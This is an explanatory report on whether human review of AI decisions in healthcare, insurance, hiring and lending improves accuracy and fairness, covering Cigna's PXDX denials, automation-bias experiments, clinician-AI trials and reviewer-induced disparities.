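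### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative news organization, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna denied claims in bulk through a system called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"). The system used a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches.

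Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 75 doctors. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each denial manually would require many more medical directors and raise administrative costs. He also said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

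Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for certain routine screenings and denied no care, because the reviews took place after treatment. In court it called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

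One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his file and found the test medically necessary.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so 95% of the denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. After the report, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a congressional committee, wrote to Cigna with questions about the process. ProPublica reports that her letter cited a reversal rate of about 80%, but that figure was for advance approval requests, so it doesn't show how many PXDX denials were wrong. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble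 complying with state law.

Patients also sued. Their insurance policies said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that interpretation in March 2025. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that the policies didn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

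The ruling is narrower than that phrase suggests, because it interprets the wording of particular policies and came at a stage when Judge Drozd had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the policy terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that, for three of the six patients, the disputed claims had never gone through PXDX. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients can struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claims.

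The claim that Cigna breached its duties to policyholders and an unfair competition claim both went forward, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties propose to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. Another proposed class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

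If ProPublica's account is right, the review was clearly nominal. But this doesn't show that doctors can't review claims, because the process gave them no realistic chance to do so. The independent doctor who read van Terheyden's file reached a different conclusion. These denials came before California's SB 1120 took effect.

### What effective oversight needs

Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers can obtain, notice and correctly interpret signs of a problem, and whether they can then act on them. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add that overseers need rigorous training, regular reviews and enough authority to challenge the system. Together these frameworks suggest five conditions:

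- **Information:** The reviewer can see the relevant facts about the patient and knows when the software tends to fail.
- **Power:** The reviewer can change the outcome before it causes harm.
- **Time:** The reviewer can examine the case properly.
- **Competence:** The reviewer can judge both the case and the software's output.
- **Motives:** The reviewer wants to find errors and doesn't suffer for reporting them.

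Suppose a radiologist has 80 scans to read in an eight-hour shift, or six minutes for each. The software has marked a headache patient's scan as normal and moved it down the queue. The radiologist can still change the report, but may not open the scan for three hours, by which time it could be too late to prevent harm.

The request form lists "headache" but doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds or that the patient's neck is stiff. The radiologist could phone the emergency doctor, but a five-minute call would use most of the time available for the scan. The radiologist is good at finding blood on a scan but has never learned which kinds of bleed the software tends to miss. The department also counts the scans each radiologist finishes, so the radiologist's figures look better after agreeing with the software than after calling the doctor. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity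 targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

All five conditions have to hold for the same patient. If each held 90% of the time and they were independent, all five would hold 59% of the time. In practice they probably fail together, because a crowded night leaves the radiologist less time, makes information harder to get and increases the pressure to agree. So the hospital may have good oversight on quiet days but very little when patients wait longest.

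### The defenders' reply

Defenders of human review can reply that these are faults in how the hospital organized the work. The hospital could put the patient's symptoms on the request form, stop the software from moving scans down the queue, and drop the productivity target. It could also have the radiologist record a first impression before seeing the software's answer. Green himself considers this method promising and accepts that research could improve oversight.

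Kandikatla and Radeljić, like the French draft guide, would match the form of supervision to the risk. Lighter monitoring of low-risk outputs could free some of the radiologist's time, provided the hospital doesn't add more scans to the shift.

Green doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem. He also argues that even perfect reviewers would lend legitimacy to an inherently unjust system. That objection is strong for some police surveillance but weak for software that detects bleeding in the brain, because hardly anyone considers such software unjust.

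Defenders also point out that removing the human reviewer takes away someone the patient can talk to and argue with. Van Terheyden got his money because an independent doctor could read his file and overrule the insurer. But two company doctors had already reviewed or signed his denial, so his case supports accessible appeals more than it supports having someone sign every decision. Green would keep people in decisions that need individual judgment, so the defenders' point is a stronger objection to full automation than to Green's proposal.

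Contact may also improve the review itself. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite research on melanoma detection suggesting that patients who take part in the reasoning can prompt doctors to examine the software's answer more critically. They caution that this effect is mainly psychological and can't replace systematic oversight.

### What would settle the disagreement

Defenders expect reviewers to catch many more errors if a hospital improves their working conditions, while Green's argument suggests that the gain will be modest or that harmful overrides will cancel it out.

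Researchers could randomly assign radiologists to ordinary review or to a redesigned version with protected time, full clinical information and a first reading without the software. They would compare both groups with the software alone and with radiologists working without it. They would need to count the errors reviewers caught and the correct outputs reviewers wrongly changed, and track patient outcomes.

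Errors in such a trial would have to be as rare as in practice, because radiologists who expect a mistake in every fifth scan will stay unusually alert. By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 93 software errors in each group to distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 70% one. If one output in 200 is wrong, each group would need nearly 19,000 scans, and more if results vary widely between radiologists.

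Wilson and colleagues also want researchers to record how often people override AI and to observe them at work. Observation could show whether a radiologist agrees with the software after examining the scan or because they are rushing to the next one. Independent doctors could re-examine a random sample of all an insurer's denials, including those that nobody appealed.

The value of letting patients contest decisions needs a separate test. A hospital could offer some patients a direct way to question a decision with a clinician who can change it, and compare how many errors are found with and without that offer. If few patients used it, or if mostly confident and well-educated patients did, the hospital couldn't rely on complaints to find the errors its reviewers had missed.

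## Does a clinician's review make decisions more accurate?

Review makes a system more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce by overturning correct outputs. Suppose software misreads 50 of 1,000 scans. A radiologist who corrects 40% of those errors removes 20, but if they also overturn 4% of the 950 correct readings, they add 38, and the total rises from 50 to 68. At that correction rate, review improves accuracy only if the radiologist overturns fewer than about 2.1% of the correct readings.

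The review may still be worthwhile if the 20 errors it corrects are missed bleeds and the 38 it introduces only lead to unnecessary second scans. A hospital therefore also needs to know what kinds of errors its reviewers correct and introduce.

Most studies of doctors and AI don't report how often doctors correct the software's errors or overturn its correct answers, because they were designed to test whether software helps doctors. Requiring a doctor's review makes decisions more accurate only if doctors improve on the software, and they may not, even when the software helps them.

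### Measuring both rates

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with the medical sources it cited, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

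The software helped the physicians, but the published counts imply that their final answers were less accurate than the software's advice, which was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions. Both rates can be calculated from the same counts by treating the physicians as reviewers of the software.

| Software's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
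|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |

The physicians corrected about 34% of the software's errors but also overturned about 10% of its correct answers, so the total number of errors rose from 92 to 128. At that rate of correction, they could have overturned no more than 4.8% of the correct answers without increasing the total.

These were exam questions from public collections, and the model may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate its score. The physicians also had no patient to examine. The result shows that doctors can become much more accurate with software's help and still do worse than the software alone, but it doesn't show that dermatologists make software's decisions less accurate in a clinic.

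### When the software is wrong

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, though the experiment used no AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 incorrect.

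Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Every reading came with a suggestion, so we can't tell how many of the 12 difficult mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged unaided. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Still, the gap is very large, though it was smaller for the very experienced radiologists.

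A newer experiment suggests how this happens. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was clear. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these mammograms less often and for shorter periods. Their sensitivity therefore fell at least partly because they looked less carefully, so asking them to justify their conclusions afterwards might come too late.

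False alarms from AI seem to affect experts less. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When shown a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. The share stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group provided only 30 such readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

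Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested a different fault, systematic bias in the model. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of severe breathing problems in written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased model lowered it by 11.3. On these figures, AI improves clinicians' overall accuracy only if fewer than about one in five predictions comes from the biased model.

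The researchers also gave some clinicians explanations, which were images showing the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With these explanations, the biased model reduced accuracy by 9.1 points, a slightly smaller loss that could be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of the images clearly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these images had enough evidence to reject the model's prediction but often didn't use it.

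Language models cause similar problems. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

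Physicians whose AI advice contained errors put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with error-free advice. Their overall reasoning scores were 14 points lower after statistical adjustment. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The earlier experiments used simulated or outdated software, so their figures don't show how often a current product misleads doctors. But following wrong advice is a human tendency, and it still appeared in the experiments from 2025 and 2026. Newer software makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident language may make automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it identified hadn't tested this directly.

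Errors were unnaturally common in the settings that produced all these figures, making up between 30% and 50% of suggestions in the mammography and language model experiments. This may have kept participants unusually alert, in which case the experiments understate the risk in a hospital. But radiologists may also take more care with real patients than volunteers do with test cases. The experiments show that wrong advice causes wrong answers, but not how often this harms patients.

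### Doctors, software and the two together

The most demanding goal of oversight is for a person and a system together to perform better than either alone, which Gaube and colleagues call "synergy". In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

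The medical debate largely began with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), in which Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use ordinary references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for the doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group.

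One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 for joint diagnosis, which they tested in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The doctor and the software each analyzed the case. The software then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticized both sets of diagnoses. In a trial with 70 doctors, average scores were 75% with ordinary references, 85% when doctors saw the software's analysis first, and 82% when they answered first. The software alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of doctors who used it.

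Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to the new design, since GPT-4 alone performed about equally well in both trials. This is plausible, but the trials tested different doctors at different times, and doctors may have become more used to chatbots by the second trial.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of software that reads lung tissue. They corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong without it. The software was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 cases, but the published counts imply that the pathologists' final diagnosis was wrong in 460. So in at least 340 cases, a pathologist gave a wrong diagnosis even though the software had shown the right one.

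| Trial and software | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customized GPT-4 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 with cited sources | 71% | 83% | about 88% |
| Lung pathology trial, specialized image software | at least 82% | 91% | 98% |

Doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of the four trials, though the tasks differ too much to compare results between rows. The first row gives medians, and the last two figures for AI alone were calculated from the published counts.

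A broader test had similar results. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) based its test cases on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. A randomized study added in April 2026 had 101 US generalists each write treatment plans for six cases, under three conditions: without AI, with GPT-5.4, and with any resource they liked. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but scored below the leading models alone. Those who used the chatbot sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

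Wu and colleagues also found that the physicians had good ideas that GPT-5.4 had missed. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the software's. This is the best evidence that doctors still have something to contribute, at least on these cases. The difficulty is in combining the two sets of ideas.

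Across 20 notable models and four clinical AI tools, the researchers found that between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, contained a recommendation or omission that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These also make the reviewer's task harder, because someone who checks each line of a plan can spot a dangerous drug but could overlook a test that the software never suggested.

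The scoring may have favored the software, because a program graded the plans and often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a busy doctor might take for granted. Some better-known comparisons are even less fair. Medical Economics reports a test in which Microsoft's diagnostic software reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

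Another limitation of the trials with written cases is that the software only has to interpret facts someone has already gathered. In the case of the woman with the headache, someone had already asked how quickly the pain began and checked whether her neck was stiff. In the emergency department, a nurse or doctor has to do this, so a high score for AI alone on a written case partly reflects a clinician's work. This objection applies much less to the pathology trial, since the image contains most of the information needed for the diagnosis.

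The evidence that AI helps doctors has strengthened since 2024. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on treatment decisions but slowed them down. It also cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians with language models did better on average than those without, though results varied widely between studies and there was a substantial risk of publication bias. The evidence that doctors improve on the best software hasn't strengthened in the same way. The lung software had an error rate of 2.3%, so a pathologist who corrected half of its errors would still make decisions less accurate overall by overturning more than about 1.2% of its correct diagnoses.

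### What happens in real clinics

A trial in Kenya tested a language model in the care of real patients, although the software reviewed the clinician's work rather than the other way around. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes in the background, and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a smaller problem and red for a critical one.

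NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool then showed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a whoosh through the stethoscope. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI decision support tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran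 from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

Experts who read 2,000 patients' notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool, covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Better decisions may have had little effect on outcomes because most patients in primary care recover anyway. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

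The officers often didn't fully follow sound advice in red alerts, which is quite unlike automation bias. An expert panel examined 1,000 of these alerts and judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of their 1,000 decisions unjustified. Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that her team may see five or six patients an hour. Officers who often see unhelpful alerts under such pressure may learn to dismiss good ones too.

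Researchers using written cases know the right answer and can plant an error to isolate the effect of bad advice. In a clinic, they can measure what happens to patients, but serious harm is rare and the correct diagnosis may never become known. The Kenyan trial, like the Swedish trial of breast screening, had no group in which software decided alone, so it can't show whether patients would have been better or worse off without a clinician.

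### Loss of skill

Regular use of software may also change how well clinicians work without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centers that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software highlights adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the software was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

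eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* has a headline that suggests a loss of ability, but the study can't establish one. It was observational, so the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The choice of which patients to examine without AI may also have changed. The study didn't measure whether more patients developed cancer.

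Despite these limits, the possibility matters because even a modest loss of skill could make human review harmful. Suppose the radiologist reviewing the 1,000 scans catches 40% of the software's 50 errors, which removes 20, but also overturns 2% of the 950 correct readings, which adds 19. The review then reduces the total by one error. If loss of practice lowers the catch rate to 30%, the radiologist removes only 15 errors and still adds 19, so the review increases the total by four.

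Trainees may be at greater risk. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong suggestions more often than their senior colleagues, who had presumably learned to read mammograms without such software. A trainee who always sees the software's answer first may never gain the same experience. To test this, researchers could randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI for a year and then examine all of them without it. Hospitals could schedule some unaided reading before the results are in, which would take few resources and also show whether skills are declining.

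### What improves review

The simplest suggestion is for clinicians to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* offers some support for this. It reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own opinion.

Everett and colleagues' trial suggests that judging a case before seeing the software's analysis does not always help. Doctors who saw the analysis first did no worse overall, and scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, probably because the software was usually right and deferring to it helped. Judging first makes decisions slightly less accurate when the software's advice is good, but improves them when it is bad. It is most useful when errors are dangerous, or when nobody has tested the software on similar patients.

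The software's diagnoses can also shift toward the doctor's. When the doctors in this trial answered first, they entered their diagnoses before the software produced its supposedly independent list. In a sample of 29 such cases, 48% of the software's lists included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the software went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore record both before either the doctor or the software has access to the other's.

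Another approach is to warn clinicians when an answer is uncertain. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI, who saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score from three language models of different families, shown with a red, yellow or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

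The result is promising, but planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. If all three models make the same error as ChatGPT, the light could be green when the physician needs a warning. Using models from different companies should reduce this risk. Wu and colleagues found that a model improved answers more when it reviewed those of another company's model than when it reviewed its own.

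Explanations and citations don't always make a clinician's review more accurate. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who thought a cited source supported the software's answer adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when the software was wrong and the physicians were initially right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support the software, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study of blood disorders, likewise found that showing a model's reasoning didn't undo the effect of its biased answers.

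An explanation may help more if the physician can check it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones, but made fewer of these mistakes with a system that used tools and showed its steps than with one that only reasoned. A link to a laboratory result is probably more useful to a physician than a persuasive paragraph.

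Hospitals could also have clinicians review only some cases. The program van Kolfschooten describes, for example, shows them only borderline images. Suppose the scan-reading software refers its 100 least certain cases out of 1,000, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. A radiologist with the original rates (40% of errors corrected, 4% of correct readings overturned) removes 12 errors and adds about three. The total number of errors falls to about 41, whereas reviewing every scan raised it to 68. The radiologist also has ten times as long for each referred scan.

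This works only if the software's uncertainty reliably predicts its errors. If the software were no more likely to be wrong on the referred cases than on the others, those cases would contain only five errors, and review would raise the total number of errors slightly, to about 52. Even if uncertainty did predict errors well, 20 would remain among the 900 scans that no radiologist sees. European data protection law may also forbid the arrangement.

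Training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial were still misled after 20 hours of it. But all of them were trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, has the same limitation. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random and then test everyone with both good and bad advice.

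Feedback from a hospital's own cases might teach clinicians more than a general course. The software can record the clinician's first judgment, its own output and the final decision, and staff can add the diagnosis once later tests confirm it. The hospital can then calculate how often its reviewers correct the software's errors and how often they overturn its correct answers. It should also follow up some cases where the clinician and the software agreed.

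## Do human reviewers make decisions fairer?

A reviewer can reduce errors in every group and still create a gap between groups. Suppose a triage tool is wrong for 10% of patients in both group A and group B. If a nurse corrects half of the errors in A and a fifth of those in B, and introduces none, the error rates fall to 5% and 8%. If the tool had been less accurate for B and the nurse had caught more of the errors there, the review could have narrowed the gap. Whether oversight prevents discrimination therefore depends on whose errors reviewers catch, and researchers can find this out only by comparing groups.

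### Biased advice in a mental health emergency

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline, all about men having a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might become violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or White, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

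Some participants decided alone, and the others saw advice from one of two language models. One model suggested calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. The researchers had created this bias by training GPT-2, an early language model, on only 2,000 short sentences. Some of those who received advice saw an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), while others saw only a flag when the model detected a risk of violence.

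The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means the clinicians called the police more often for the group named in the column.

| Advice | African-American men, compared with White men | Muslim men, compared with men whose religion wasn't mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
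| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men. Non-experts given biased instructions had similar ratios, 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical experience gave little protection.

The intervals for instructions and flags overlap, so the table alone is weak evidence that phrasing matters. How closely clinicians followed the biased model is better evidence. An instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that they would call (odds ratio 2.82), while a flag had no clear effect (0.87), and the intervals for these two ratios are far apart.

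Flags also weaken good advice. When the model was unbiased, an instruction to call the police raised the odds of a call by a factor of 2.74, but a flag raised them by a factor of only 1.57. A hospital that switches from instructions to flags therefore gives up some of the benefit of an accurate tool to protect against a biased one. In the emergency department, "12% risk of needing critical care" works more like a flag, while "assign level 3" is an instruction. Adam and colleagues note that some organizations tie risk scores to specific actions, as a triage threshold does.

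The clinicians showed no clear bias when they decided alone, but this may be partly because of the study's design. The summaries stated race and religion explicitly, which could have made participants more careful. A name, a voice or a photograph might have produced more biased choices. Deciding whether to call the police is also not quite a medical decision, although it resembles deciding whether to restrain a patient.

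Other evidence supports the main finding. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also followed a systematically biased model. The 2023 article *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* suggests that health workers may be especially prone to this, because people tend to trust software with analytical tasks such as diagnosis and reading images. The recent audits of language models by Young and Matthews and by Gandhi and Balas did not involve clinicians, so they measure bias in the models' advice but not how much of it would reach patients after a doctor's review.

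### When fair software widens a gap

Reviewers can also create a difference between groups when the software treats them equally. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a set of 364 photographs. For each photograph, the doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses. They then saw the software's suggestion and could add it to their list, move it to the top or ignore it. The software was about equally accurate on light and dark skin.

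Before seeing the suggestion, dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of the photographs and primary care doctors for 19%. These rates are low partly because the doctors had a single image, no medical history and no list of answers to choose from. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin.

The standard version of the software named the right disease 47% of the time. With its help, dermatologists' leading diagnoses for the eight main diseases went from 27% correct to 36%, and primary care doctors' went from 13% to 22%. But among primary care doctors, the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin grew by five percentage points. The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists.

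Groh and colleagues suggest that the primary care doctors knew too little about which diseases they could rule out on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease is typically red or pink on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on darker skin. A doctor who has only learned how it looks on light skin may reject a correct suggestion from the software or accept a wrong one. In line with this, primary care doctors who saw mostly or only White patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin even without the software.

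A hospital that tested the software alone would have concluded that it was fair. It would have needed to test the software with the doctors who would use it, and the result would have depended on which doctors it chose. Patients with dark skin probably also gained from the tool, though less than others, so withdrawing it isn't an obvious remedy. A clinic could instead send more of these patients to a dermatologist. The primary care doctors were already 4.4 points more likely to want a dermatologist's opinion when the skin was dark.

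### What doctors did in the US care program

Experiments like these use invented or simplified cases. The US care-program study provides evidence from real use, because primary care doctors helped decide which patients joined. They saw information from the patients' records, so they had a chance to notice that some patients were sicker than their scores suggested.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with those whom four simulated rules would have chosen.

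| How patients are chosen | Black share of those chosen | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Choosing at random among patients with similar scores shows what enrollment would have looked like without further judgment. The Black share of actual enrollment was 0.9 percentage points higher than under random selection. Picking the sickest patients at each score would have raised it by 8.6 points, so the doctors achieved about a tenth of the possible correction. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even this may overstate the doctors' effect, because by the paper's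 own test, chance could easily explain the 0.9 points (p = 0.83).

The last column shows that the enrolled patients had about as many chronic conditions as patients drawn at random from those with similar scores, so the process doesn't seem to have picked out sicker people of any race.

Enrollment depended not only on doctors but also on the patient's clinic, continuous insurance coverage and not living in a nursing home. Some doctors may have preferred patients they expected to benefit, who weren't necessarily those with the most illnesses. The figures therefore describe the whole process at one hospital, not just doctors' judgment. But a hospital that relies on review relies on that whole process, which here left most of the disparity in place.

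### An experiment on hiring and lending

The largest recent test of whether oversight prevents discrimination was in hiring and lending, not medicine. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and reported it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. In the summer of 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The profiles gave gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score.

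The applicants were real people who had earlier done two tasks, adding up numbers against the clock and deciding how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from either a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favored men and Germans, or a "fair" model, which used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told them which model they had.

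This explanation made no measurable difference. The professionals followed both models equally often and rated them equally fair. They chose the applicant with the strongest recommendation only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the software.

Without software, the professionals tended to favor women and Germans. The generic model shifted their choices towards men and away from Italians. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, describes the gender shift as a reversal into discrimination against women. The full report shows this reversal mainly among male professionals. The fair model removed the gender difference, but German professionals still favored Germans.

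The conference paper concludes that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. This is partly true, but personal preferences influenced choices about as much with software as without it, so the fair model didn't worsen prejudice or eliminate it.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the software and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. People's own accounts may not show how much they rely on the software. In the experiment, participants who said they relied on it were no more likely than others to follow it. A hospital that surveys its nurses about how critically they treat a triage tool could therefore get a misleading answer.

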